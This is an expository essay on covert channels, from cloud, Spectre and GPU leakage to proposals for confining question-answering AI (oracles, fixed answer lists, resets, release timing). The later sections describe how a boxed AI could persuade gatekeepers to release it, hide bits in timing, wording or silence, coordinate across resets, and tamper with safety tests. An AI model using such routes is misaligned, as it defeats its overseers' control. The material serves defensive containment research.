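The Common Criteria, the standard that replaced the Orange Book, gives no figure for acceptable leakage. Governments in North America and Europe developed it in the 1990s as shared rules for evaluating security products. The Common Criteria (2022) classes covert channels as "illicit information flows" and leaves their maximum speed to whoever writes the requirements for a product.

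### A blank for the maximum capacity

The Common Criteria is a catalogue of requirements. Buyers select from it to specify a type of product, developers select from it to describe a particular product, and both fill in the blanks. Four of the requirements deal with illicit flows. Depending on which is selected, the product must limit the capacity of some flows, limit some and prevent others, prevent them all, or monitor flows that exceed a set capacity. Where a requirement includes a "maximum capacity", the buyer or developer supplies the figure and the types of flow it covers.

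These options resemble the 1993 policy of eliminating, limiting or auditing a channel, but without the figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. The standard also suggests letting administrators change the level at which monitoring starts, much as the National Computer Security Center had wanted each site to set its own limits. But a product that keeps a channel under 10,000 bits per second can meet the requirement as fully as one that keeps it under 1. An author can also leave out all four requirements. The 2022 edition remains in use, and the Common Criteria (2025) errata correct it without introducing a new approach to the problem.

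Designers can still enforce a bandwidth limit. Prendergast (2017), in *Covert Channels over Network Traffic*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the example of a connection that carries 100 messages per second. If the receiver can time each message to the nearest millisecond, a sender who chooses among ten delays conveys log₂ 10 bits per message, or about 332 bits per second. If the system releases messages only on ticks 10 milliseconds apart, the sender can only use a tick or skip it, which caps the channel at 100 bits per second. A message that arrives 4 milliseconds after a tick must wait another 6. Reducing the number of messages would also slow the leak, but probably by no more than it slowed legitimate traffic.

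### Virtual machines on shared hardware

Cloud computing put strangers' programs on the same machine again. Many customers' rented virtual machines run on one physical computer, and a hypervisor (a virtual-machine monitor like the VAX security kernel) keeps them apart. But they still share hardware such as the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A sender can either fill the cache, pushing out the receiver's data, or leave the cache alone, and the receiver can tell which by timing its own reads.

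In 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues built a covert channel between virtual machines in Amazon's EC2 cloud, according to *Whispers in the Hyper-space* (Wu, Xu and Wang, 2012). It carried 0.2 bits per second, a rate the Orange Book would have accepted in most environments. A later study reached 3.2 bits per second with about 9 per cent errors, or a capacity of 1.77 bits per second after allowing for the errors. Many people concluded from these low rates that covert channels could do little harm in a cloud.

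Wu and colleagues blamed the low rates on the earlier channels' method. It required the sender and receiver to take strict turns, but the hypervisor often ran other virtual machines in between. A program in a virtual machine also couldn't determine which part of the cache its data would occupy, and the hypervisor kept moving virtual machines between processor cores, some of which shared no cache.

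They used the memory bus instead, because every processor in the machine depends on it. Their channel uses atomic instructions, which read and change a piece of memory in a single step so that programs on different processors can coordinate. While one of these instructions runs, no other processor can access the same memory. The processor usually ensures this by locking one cache line, the unit in which a cache stores data. But if the data straddle two lines, older processors lock the whole bus, and the other processors have to wait. The sender locks the bus repeatedly to send a 1 and stops to send a 0. The receiver tells them apart by timing its own access to main memory, which is slower when the bus is locked.

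Newer machines had no shared bus to lock, but the channel still worked. The hardware got the same effect as a lock by making every processor finish its outstanding memory operations, which caused a delay that was just as easy to detect.

The receiver performs the same operations as the sender, so each slows the other down. If the sender detects no slowdown, the hypervisor has probably paused the receiver, and the sender repeats the data. The slowdown serves the same purpose as the third file in Lampson's file-lock scheme, which signaled to the sender that a bit had arrived.

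On a laboratory server, the channel carried 747 bits per second with 0.09 per cent errors. To test it on EC2, Wu and colleagues started four groups of 40 virtual machines from two accounts and found two pairs that shared a computer. The channel ran at 344 bits per second until the hypervisor began to restrict the two virtual machines for using too much processor time. With slower signalling and stronger error correction, it still carried 108 bits per second, just above the Orange Book's threshold for a high rate. At that rate, the channel could leak more than a megabyte a day.

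In *BusMonitor* (2013), Saltaformaggio, Xu and Zhang rebuilt the channel without error correction and reached 146 bytes (1,168 bits) per second, with an error rate of 11 per cent. If the errors were independent single-bit flips, the channel's capacity was about 580 bits per second, less than the error-corrected rate on Wu and colleagues' server.

Saltaformaggio and colleagues also found a way to close the channel with little loss of performance. Their hypervisor replaces each atomic instruction in a customer's program with a request to itself, then briefly pauses that customer's other processors and carries out the operation without locking the bus. When an attacker locked the bus constantly, a test web server on the same machine took 1,031 milliseconds to produce a page instead of 850. With the defence, it took 854. But the defence worked on only one channel, and its designers did not expect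 any single measure to secure a cloud.

Amazon already sold a more general remedy: customers could pay not to share a computer with others. In January 2012, this cost $10 an hour plus an extra 23.5 per cent on the hourly price of each virtual machine. By Wu and colleagues' figures, a customer with 20 small machines would pay about seven times the normal price.

Researchers later made the cache channel much faster. In *Hello from the Other Side* (2017), Schwarz and Weber demonstrated one on Amazon's cloud that was reliable enough to carry SSH, a standard protocol for encrypted remote login. The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017) reported a speed of more than 45 kilobytes (about 360,000 bits) per second. Schwarz and Weber said they knew of no countermeasure.

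Cloud providers had less reason to worry about such channels than the military did. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, considered them impossible to prevent in a public cloud, because a virtual machine that wants to send data out can use the internet. For most customers the greater danger is a *side channel*, in which the victim leaks information by accident and an attacker observes it. For example, *Researchers show how side-channel attacks can be used to steal encryption keys* (2015) describes how a team at Worcester Polytechnic Institute recovered RSA encryption keys on Amazon's servers without a Trojan horse or the owner's cooperation.

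### Spectre, Meltdown and a leak of 15 bits per hour

Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws made public in January 2018, showed that a covert channel can be dangerous even without a malicious sender. Both arise because processors save time by working ahead. When a program reaches a decision whose outcome is not yet known, the processor predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but any data it loaded stay in the cache.

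In one version of Spectre, a program checks that a requested position lies within a list before reading it. The attacker makes valid requests until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, then requests a position outside the list, where a secret is stored. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the secret and uses it to decide which memory location to load next. The check then fails and the processor discards the secret, but the attacker can work out its value by timing memory accesses to find which location is in the cache. Meltdown uses the same kind of channel to get data out of the operating system's protected memory.

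The sender is therefore a benign program, or the processor itself, acting through instructions that officially never took effect. Analysts who searched a specification or source code for covert channels, as the Orange Book's evaluators expected, would have had no reason to examine such instructions.

In *NetSpectre* (2018), Schwarz, Lipp and colleagues carried out a Spectre attack over a network without running any code on the target. The attacker sends requests to a program that contains a suitable check and measures how long the replies take. One version uses the cache, and the other uses the part of the processor that does vector calculations, which switches off when idle and takes a moment to start again.

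| Attack | Bits per hour | Bits per second | Time to leak a 64-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache, local network | 15 | 0.004 | 4.3 hours |
| Vector unit, local network | 60 | 0.017 | 64 minutes |
| Between virtual machines in Google's cloud | about 3 | 0.0008 | about 21 hours |

All three rates are far below 0.1 bits per second, or 360 bits per hour, the level below which a channel would have been ignored under the 1993 policy. Yet Schwarz and colleagues reported the attack to Intel in March 2018 and agreed to delay publication until late July, as researchers normally do with a serious vulnerability.

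Researchers had good reasons to take a leak of even 15 bits per hour seriously. The attacker can choose which part of the memory to read, and so can target a key. Malicious software can also stay on a system for weeks or months, and in 30 days this rate adds up to 10,800 bits, enough for five 2,048-bit keys. Some of the leaks they studied reveal only where a program keeps its data in memory. But operating systems randomise these locations to make other attacks harder, so a few bits about them can make a larger theft possible.

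When the sender and receiver ran on the same machine, the vector-unit channel carried 125 bytes per second, about 60,000 times the rate over the network.

### Time protection in seL4

Ge and colleagues returned to the aim of eliminating timing channels. They worked on seL4, a very small operating-system kernel whose developers had already proved that programs could not use any state the kernel handles as a storage channel. The proof did not cover timing channels. Ge and colleagues wanted the kernel to provide *time protection*, just as operating systems already protect one program's memory from another. Unlike fuzzy time, time protection leaves programs with an accurate clock and tries to ensure that nothing they measure depends on another program's secrets.

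The kernel divides large caches among security domains, the groups of programs it has to keep apart. A memory address determines which part of the cache its data can occupy, so the kernel gives each domain only addresses that map to its own part. Each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel, because the kernel's code and data leave traces in the cache too.

The kernel can't divide the small caches inside a processor core in this way, so it clears them whenever the core switches to another domain. Clearing takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, and this delay would create a new channel, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next domain. It also blocks interrupts that belong to other domains, since a sender could otherwise set a timer to interrupt the receiver.

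To show why each domain needs its own kernel, Ge and colleagues built a channel that used the traces a shared kernel leaves in the cache. At one signal every 2 milliseconds, it leaked 0.79 bits per signal, or 395 bits per second. Separate kernels reduced the leak to an estimated 0.0006 bits per signal, and Ge and colleagues considered the channel closed or negligible. At the same signal rate, that estimate comes to 0.3 bits per second, which is below the Orange Book's limit of 1 bit per second but above its threshold for auditing.

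The protection had little effect on speed. Giving a program only half the cache slowed most of the test programs by less than 2 per cent on an Intel processor and less than 1 per cent on an Arm processor, though one program on the Arm machine slowed by 6.5 per cent. Switching between domains on the Intel machine took 30 microseconds instead of about 0.2, but this happened only once every 10 milliseconds or so. When Ge and colleagues ran four of the programs alongside an attacker, the effect of full protection ranged from a 5.5 per cent slowdown to a 5.8 per cent gain. Some programs ran faster because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache.

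The remaining obstacles were in the hardware:

- **Clearing the caches.** The Intel processor had no usable instruction for clearing only the small caches. The kernel had to fill them with other data, which depended on undocumented details of how the caches worked.
- **Prefetching.** Processors try to load data before a program needs them, and the kernel could not reset the record of past activity that guides this. Ge and colleagues blamed prefetching for a channel that still leaked 0.05 bits per signal, down from 2.7.
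- **The memory bus.** The kernel could not divide the bus between domains. To confine an untrusted program, it had to let only one domain run at a time, even on a machine with several cores.

The last restriction rules out the sharing that makes a cloud profitable. For a cloud, Ge and colleagues aimed to stop only side channels, and they thought a side channel through the bus was probably infeasible.

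Since then, researchers have tried to extend seL4's proofs to timing channels. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that a proof is possible if the hardware meets a contract specifying which state the operating system can clear or divide. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formalises time protection in a way that can be connected to the earlier proofs, but notes that the hardware tested so far lacked the means to close every channel.

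### Shared AI accelerators

Much of this sharing now happens on graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models. GPUs are expensive, so providers divide them among users. Researchers have found covert channels at several levels of separation between these users.

Users are least separated when they run programs on the same GPU at the same time. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) built a covert channel from competition for the unit that fetches data from memory. The channel got faster with each of the three generations of Nvidia chips they tested. Millen had pointed out this problem with any limit based on the hardware of its day.

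Programs on different GPUs can communicate through NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) sent data by making transfers on a shared link slower or faster.

An Nvidia GPU can also be split into partitions with their own hardware resources. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that partitions of the GH200 chip still share a pool of counters that record how often the GPU uses each region of the main computer's memory. After 256 uses, the system moves that region's data closer to the GPU. The sender can take over the receiver's counter by using many other regions, and the receiver then notices that its data have not moved.

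Even tenants on separate GPUs may share the host computer's memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) sent a 1 by writing to many different pages of that memory and a 0 by pausing. The writes slowed the receiver's reads slightly but measurably.

| Source | Sender and receiver | Bits per second | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
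| Han and Talbot | Two programs on one GPU | 20 million on the oldest chip, 44 million on the newest | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two GPUs joined by NVLink | 70,590 | 4.78% |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Two hardware partitions of one GPU | 8,500, or 15,500 with a second set of counters | 1.5%, or about 5% |
| Song and colleagues | Two GPUs that share only host memory | 20 | Near zero |

The slowest of these channels still runs at twenty times the Orange Book's limit for most environments. Rates in this table are lower where separation is stronger, but the experiments used different machines and methods, so separation may not account for all of the difference.

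Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider their findings a security issue. It called the side-channel leakage coarse-grained and said that tenants who don't trust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack does not need a shared link. The data a channel exposes can matter more than its speed. NetSpectre was hundreds of thousands of times slower than the researchers' GH200 covert channel, but it could read any part of a victim's memory, whereas the GH200 channel carries only data that a program on the victim's side sends.

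Several of these papers also describe side channels, where the victim does not cooperate. Song and colleagues timed reads of their own memory to estimate the length of a language model's answers on another GPU, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. They could also tell whether the model had refused a request with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy, weighting refusals and answers equally, if refusals were shorter than other answers. The full attack succeeded on about two thirds of new runs of the victim's program, but it did not work on a production system that moved data in short bursts.

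The proposed defences resemble those of the 1980s and 1990s. Zhang and colleagues suggested restricting access to the GPU's performance counters and making its clock less precise. Song and colleagues placed the two tenants on separate memory controllers, which cut the delay from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one. They also evened out the amount of host memory that the victim's transfers touched. With each measure in place, the attacker did no better than guessing.

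### Evidence of use in real attacks

Researchers made all these measurements on attacks they set up themselves, so the measurements show what a spy could do but not whether any spy has done it. Millen wrote in 1999 that everyone asked whether covert channels were a real threat, and that for many years nobody answered because the subject was so sensitive. Then, at a workshop, someone asked Robert Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, whether any malicious party had actually tried to exploit one, and he answered only "Yes."

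Morris was in a position to know, but in Millen's account he named no attacker, system or date. Nor did he say whether the attempt succeeded, how fast the channel was, or whether limiting its capacity would have helped. His answer concerned deliberate signalling, in which a program inside the system tries to send data out. Thefts of keys through side channels need no such program, so they would not confirm his answer.

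Deliberate signalling is harder to arrange. Millen pointed out that a spy has to plant a Trojan horse, which must find the right data, encode them and leak them over a long period while a second program receives them. Both programs must do this without setting off an alarm. Wu and colleagues thought this worthwhile mainly when firewalls and traffic logs monitor the ordinary routes for sending data out. A spy whose Trojan horse can open a normal network connection unnoticed has little need for a covert channel. Real cases are therefore most likely to be found in closely guarded systems, whose owners have the most reason to keep a leak secret.

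## Proposals to restrict what a question-answering AI can output

In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that confining an AI more intelligent than its users was "intrinsically impractical". From about 2010, philosophers and computer scientists examined confinement in more detail. They were less concerned with stolen data than with the risk that such a system might use its messages to persuade people to give it more control over the outside world.

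### From a leakproof world to a short list of answers

The philosopher David Chalmers considered developing advanced AI inside a simulated world that let nothing out, so that people could study the AI before giving it access to the real world. He concluded in 2010 that a truly "leakproof" world was impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI has to affect people to be useful to them, and even observing it lets some information out. He also wanted to stop information from leaking in, because an AI that had read human texts could model its observers' psychology and work out how to get them to release it.

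In the same year, Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* suggested reducing the output to one bit. He first imagined asking an AI for a mathematical proof and using an automatic filter to pass on only valid proofs. But a valid proof could still contain an encoded threat, so his second filter tells the user only whether the AI succeeded. People can then consider in advance everything the AI could do.

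Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, connected the problem to Lampson's. His paper *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) tried to formalise Chalmers's question. In a shorter account, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy credits Lampson with posing the problem in 1973 and adopts Lampson's four rules and his distinction between legitimate and covert channels. A text terminal is a legitimate channel for an AI, while the processor's cooling fan would be a covert one if the AI could use it to send Morse code.

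Yampolskiy proposed asking an AI only "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without it. Suppose scientists have two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, and each needs three years of work. The AI tells them which to try first, which takes one bit. If exactly one cure works, finding it by choosing at random would take four and a half years on average. An honest answer cuts this to three years, and a malicious one raises it to six, which could also happen by chance. The choice of question limits the harm here as much as the length of the answer does, because a one-bit answer could do more harm if the question were whether to connect the AI to the internet.

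Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, also published a study in 2012 of *oracle AI*, a system that people confine and use only to answer questions. Armstrong's shorter paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, recommends reducing the bandwidth of its output. An AI that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need much longer to manipulate anyone than one that can hold a conversation. Each such answer carries at most 1.6 bits. In a probability given to three significant figures, the figures alone could take 900 values and carry up to 9.8 bits.

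This is the reasoning behind a limit on a covert channel, but the harm here is persuasion. Armstrong's evidence came from informal experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and another person played its gatekeeper. The gatekeeper would receive $10 for refusing to let the AI out. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five games. Five games are weak evidence about how often this would happen, and even weaker evidence about multiple-choice answers, since Yudkowsky could argue freely.

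Armstrong also suggested auditing the answers. People would ask only questions they could answer themselves, given time, and would check a random sample of the answers after receiving them all. A thousand checks without an error would make it very likely that the AI answers falsely less than 0.3 per cent of the time. But an AI that lied once in 10,000 answers would have a 90 per cent chance of passing the same test, and one lie might be enough for its purpose.

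Yampolskiy then wrote *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) with James Babcock and János Kramár. The paper draws more broadly on computer security and covers how to test AI safely before use. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.) In slides with the same title, Babcock lists "no unexpected input or output channels" among the properties of a good container. One of his examples of an unexpected channel is a program that reads and writes memory in a pattern that causes radio interference, which a modified mobile phone can pick up.

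Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, sorted safeguards by how inconvenient they would be. *Light containment* uses convenient tools such as firewalls and virtual machines, *medium containment* adds modest inconvenience, and *heavy containment* has to hold even against a superintelligence. They classed limiting the AI to a small number of yes-or-no questions as heavy containment, and wanted the system to shuffle the answers securely before releasing them.

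Shuffling the answers makes it harder for the AI to spread a message over several of them. Ten yes-or-no answers in a known order can form 1,024 different messages. If a reader sees them in random order and can't recover the original order, the AI controls only the number of yeses, which has 11 possible values. However, a reader who needs to know which answer belongs to which question has to recover the order, which makes all 1,024 messages possible again.

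Babcock and colleagues doubted that developers would accept heavy containment, because it would put them behind their competitors. Similarly, few customers had wanted systems that met the highest Orange Book ratings.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke turned the idea into a formal design. They assumed a worst case in which the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and could write at least one message that would lead people to release it. If such an AI can choose any message, it will choose one that gets it released.

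Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list *L* of permitted answers, and its designers leave out any answer that might lead to an escape. The simplest list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length *K* of the shortest dangerous message and permit only messages shorter than *K*. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave no method for estimating *K*, and the estimate would have to account for how a reader would react to messages that nobody has yet thought of.

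The list does not make the answers accurate, so the AI also needs a reward for choosing well. Suppose *L* is a list of companies and the question is which one's shares will perform best next week. The reward for answer *o* could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With five companies, the best choice earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0.

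The reward must be *episodic*, which means that the AI tries to maximise only the reward for its current answer. Even with a cap on each answer, an AI that also tried to maximise later rewards could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together persuade someone to release it.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested resetting an oracle after every yes-or-no answer, much as Lampson had required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, examined whether such an AI could still smuggle out a dangerous message. He thought this might be possible in principle but was unsure whether it was in practice, partly because the AI would have to hide that some of its answers were dishonest. Although a reset erases the AI's memory, fresh copies can still follow the same plan without communicating if each can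 tell from the question how far the series has got. Rewarding the AI separately for each episode removes their reason to do so, provided that training has produced an AI that cares only about the current episode.

Using several oracles raises the same problem. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each oracle has only 32 possible messages, all safe when read alone, but the reader sees one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, and nobody has shown that all the pairs are safe.

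The design still works if people can check the first half before they ask for the second. They reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the next one, so the first gains nothing from a later escape. If they can judge the first half only when they have both, the two oracles can each supply part of a dangerous message and both gain from the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended questions that people can divide into small parts and check one at a time. Developers who estimated covert channels separately also missed what a spy could do by combining them, but they could not check each bit before the next one arrived.

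An oracle can also influence the very events it predicts. If investors buy whatever shares it names, almost any company on the list may turn out to be the right answer, and the AI can choose which. Armstrong and O'Rourke called a question *top answer preserving* if publishing the answer does not change which answer is best. In symbols, with ∅ standing for a blank answer,

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

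where both sides search over all the answers o′ in *L*. Which of four regions will have the most rain next week meets this condition, because the forecast does not affect the weather. Shortening an answer does not help when a question fails the condition. A single "yes" to the question of whether a bank will collapse could start a run on it.

Their other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, does not limit the length of answers. The system hides a few answers, chosen at random, from everyone, and an automatic process later scores them against what happened. The AI earns a reward only for these hidden answers, so it gains nothing by influencing a reader. The design works only for questions that an automatic process can score, but it shows that limiting bandwidth is one of several ways to stop an oracle from manipulating people.

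### The answer is not a covert channel

Lampson's categories apply to a question-answering AI as follows:

| Channel in Lampson's paper | Counterpart in a question-answering AI | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory kept between calls | Anything the AI retains from earlier questions | Reset the AI after each answer |
| Storage, such as the file locks | Files, logs or caches that other programs can read | Run the AI on its own machine |
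| Legitimate channel: the bill | The choice and wording of an answer | Permit only answers from a fixed list |
| Covert channel: load on the system | The time an answer takes, power use, fan noise | Release answers at a fixed time and isolate the machine |

Like the bill, the AI's answer is a channel intended to carry information. The Orange Book's limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second did not apply to such channels. A multilevel system could send an authorised user any amount of data through a permitted route. So those limits are a precedent for restricting the hidden signals around an answer, but not the answer itself.

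The reader also differs, since the bill went to the service's owner, whom the customer did not trust, while an oracle's answer goes to the customer. Lampson's definition of confinement allows a service to send information to its customer, and he expected a customer who got a wrong result to have evidence of it. The customer of an AI more capable than any expert may have no such evidence.

Masking can't solve this problem completely. It worked for the bill because customers could calculate the amount themselves, but a customer who could do the same for the oracle's answer would not need the oracle. The customer can determine the answer's form and release time but has to leave at least one choice to the AI, and that choice needs a numerical limit.

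### Secrecy and integrity

The harm from a bad answer is closer to a breach of integrity than of secrecy. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, distinguishes the two. A secrecy policy like Bell and LaPadula's bars sensitive data from reaching people without clearance. An integrity policy like the one Kenneth Biba published in 1977 bars untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy inputs.

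The National Computer Security Center wrote in 1993 that covert channels matter for both secrecy and integrity. To illustrate an integrity breach, it described a program that prints signed cheques and contains a Trojan horse. When a trusted employee runs the program, the Trojan horse sends a message to an untrusted user's program, which the policy allows. The untrusted user then sends instructions back through a covert channel. As a result, the company pays people it should not pay, although no secret has leaked. The Trojan horse receives the illicit signal in this example, whereas it is usually the sender.

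With an oracle, the AI is the untrusted source, and the person who acts on its answers is in the position of the cheque program. Babcock and colleagues recognized this side of the problem in their work on containment, where they pointed out that disconnecting an AI from the internet does not stop it from tampering with the tests meant to show whether it is safe.

A strict integrity policy would make an oracle useless. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command-line tool for AI agents, uses a rule that permits an action only if the decision to take it rests entirely on inputs from trusted sources. Under that rule, nobody could act on the advice of an AI they did not trust. Restricting the answer to a few bits is a compromise that lets an untrusted source slightly influence a trusted decision.

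Some AI agent designs already work this way. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system called FIDES, in which a main model plans the work and an isolated model reads untrusted material such as emails. That material may contain a *prompt injection*, text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The main model specifies the type of answer it will accept, and the software prevents the isolated model from producing anything else.

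FIDES ranks these types by how much information they can carry, from true-or-false values to choices from a fixed list to free text. If the question is whether an email contains an invoice, the main model receives only "true" or "false". An attacker's instructions can't fit into that answer, and neither can much stolen data, so the restriction protects both integrity and secrecy. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. An email could still trick the isolated model into answering "true", and the main model might then pay a false invoice.

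Capacity therefore means something different for the two kinds of policy. A spy and a Trojan horse agree on a code beforehand, so any signal the spy can detect may carry a secret. An oracle's reader has no such agreement with the AI, so if an answer arrives at 14 minutes past the hour instead of 15, the reader learns nothing and acts no differently, even though the delay could in theory carry information. The factor-of-k bound also does not determine how much harm a misleading answer can do, since it limits what someone gains by reading an output.

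There are still reasons to count the timing of an answer. Somebody else, such as an accomplice or another copy of the AI with access to the records, may know the code. Timing can also influence a reader directly. A quick reply may look confident, and a warning that arrives just after the deadline for a decision is useless.

A short list of possible answers also helps integrity in a way that bits per second do not measure, because the customer can decide how to respond to every answer before asking the question. With four answers, a committee can write four plans and reject the question if any of them would be dangerous. An 8-bit answer would require 256 plans, and a 20-bit answer more than a million. Christiano saw this benefit in a one-bit output, but it depends on people following the plans they wrote.

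### Counting the outcomes

The number of permitted answers gives the correct number of bits only if the AI can vary nothing else. For example, an oracle with four permitted answers then conveys log₂ 4 = 2 bits per answer.

If the AI also controls when the answer appears, and an observer can distinguish 64 release times, the four answers and 64 times make 4 × 64 = 256 possible outcomes, or 8 bits. The timing carries 6 of those bits, three times as many as the answer. If the 64 times are a minute apart but the computer's log records times to the second, an observer who reads the log can distinguish 3,840 release times, and the total rises to 13.9 bits.

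An AI can also convey information by not responding. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device for monitoring the data that enter and leave a group of AI computers, lists a "failure channel" among the leaks that would remain. In this channel, the AI doesn't respond to certain inputs and makes this look like a hardware fault or a software error.

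| What the AI can choose | Outcomes | Bits per question | Bits in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 4 answers, at a fixed time | 4 | 2 | 200 |
| The same, or silence | 5 | 2.32 | 232 |
| One of 4 answers, at any of 64 times | 256 | 8 | 800 |
| The same, or silence | 257 | 8.006 | 801 |
| One of 4 answers in any of 4 spellings, at any of 64 times | 1,024 | 10 | 1,000 |

Silence adds very little when the AI has 256 possible outcomes, but it adds 16 per cent to the capacity of the 2-bit oracle. A designer who has removed the larger channels should therefore deal with silence too. The designer can bring the total back to exactly 2 bits by releasing every answer at the same fixed time and sending a default answer if the AI has not produced one.

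The last row allows for small differences such as "Yes", "yes", "YES" and "Yes.", which a reader would treat as the same answer but a program could tell apart. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system to run AI agents, lists similar ways of signalling. An agent can vary the interval between its requests, the length of its outputs, whether it makes a request, and which of several acceptable summaries or phrasings it uses.

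AgenticOS also uses remedies familiar from older systems. It sends requests only in fixed time windows, pads outputs to standard sizes, requires fixed formats for the most sensitive work, and limits rates. Its stated aim is to leave only slow channels that people can model and monitor, which is close to the Orange Book's guidance for developers in the 1980s.

### Why an oracle's interface is easier to count

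Developers of multilevel operating systems could never be sure they had found every covert channel in a design. An oracle needs only one route to its reader, so its designers can start with none and add the few outcomes they want.

For the four-answer oracle, the interface could be a small separate device that works like this:

1. The customer writes four answers, chooses a default and sets a release time, all before the AI sees the question.
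2. The device sets a two-bit memory cell to the default. The AI can change this cell but nothing else in the device.
3. At the release time, the device reads the cell and locks it.
4. The device displays its own copy of the chosen answer. It never passes on any text that the AI wrote.

Two bits of memory always hold one of four values, so the AI cannot give an invalid answer. If it crashes or refuses to respond, the reader sees the default or whatever value the AI last stored. The customer determines the wording, length and timing, as Lampson's masking rule requires, and the AI chooses only which of the four values to store.

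The fourth step also protects the reader's computer. In his slides, Babcock gives examples of text that can act on the computer displaying it. Older versions of xterm, a common terminal program, could run commands hidden in the text they displayed. Certain sequences of characters changed the window's title and then made xterm enter that title as if the user had typed it. An image can also exploit a flaw in the software that opens it. A limit on the number of bits would make such attacks harder, but displaying only text that the customer wrote prevents them.

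A fixed release time slows the system down, as delays did in older systems. If most questions take the AI a minute but a few take an hour, every answer has to wait an hour. The customer can avoid some of this waiting by setting a shorter time for questions that look easy. This leaks nothing as long as the customer sets the time before the AI starts work and does not adjust it in response to the AI's behavior.

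The count covers only information that passes through the device. An AI might still signal by changing how much power it uses or, if it shares a processor with other programs, by slowing them down. For this reason, the 2026 proposal for monitoring AI computers makes physical isolation a separate requirement. A dedicated machine in a shielded room would remove many of these channels. They were so hard to remove from clouds and multilevel systems because those systems had to keep sharing resources efficiently, which a dedicated machine would not need to do. But the designers would again have to find every channel, this time among the machine's physical effects.

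Counting also becomes much harder when people want a written answer. A page of 2,000 characters at 8 bits each can hold 16,000 bits. Ordinary language uses only a small fraction of the possible character combinations, but no one can list all the pages that would make an acceptable report. If a summary has 20 places where either of two words would do equally well, an AI can hide 20 bits in it without changing the meaning. A fixed format removes some of this freedom, but it also removes some information a reader might want.

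*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that developers want advanced AI because of its large effects on the world. An invention is a rich channel of influence, and people may not be able to check that it does only what they asked. A four-answer oracle can avoid this problem if people drew up four designs themselves and want to know which to build first. If the AI drew up the designs, they are part of its output too, and the choice between them adds only 2 bits to a message that may already be millions of bits long.

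## Capacity limits when an AI chooses what to leak

A device with four permitted answers limits how many bits an AI can send, but the AI still chooses which ones to send. Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford examines this choice in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*. He argues that a limit on bits holds no matter who is sending, but no longer limits harm if the sender and receiver can both work out which single fact matters most.

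### From Lampson's bill to the credit score

Schroeder de Witt changes Lampson's example one assumption at a time. Lampson's customer could close the channel through the bill by calculating the bill herself. Schroeder de Witt supposes that she can't, because the calculation is part of a complicated proprietary program that would be too expensive to rewrite. She can tell whether a bill is roughly plausible but not whether it is exactly right. She therefore can't use masking and can only bound what the owner learns, which is at most the capacity of one bill multiplied by the number of bills.

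He then supposes that the service and its owner are strategic, so each can reason about what the other will do. They also share ordinary knowledge about the world, which gives them *Schelling points*, options that stand out so clearly that two parties can choose the same one without communicating. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the information desk.

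Suppose the customer's data is a financial record of 2,000 characters, and a bill can carry 10 bits. A program that leaks the record from the beginning gives away one character and a quarter of the next. A strategic service instead picks whatever would damage the customer most, such as her credit score. A score from 300 to 850 has 551 possible values, so 10 bits are enough to send it exactly, and one bit is enough to say whether it falls below a lender's cut-off. The owner also has to know that the bits encode the score and not, say, her age. The service doesn't need to use any bits to indicate this if both can tell that the score is the fact most worth knowing.

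The two programs each leak 10 bits, so the customer's bound is correct for both, but she can't use it to determine which 10 bits will leak.

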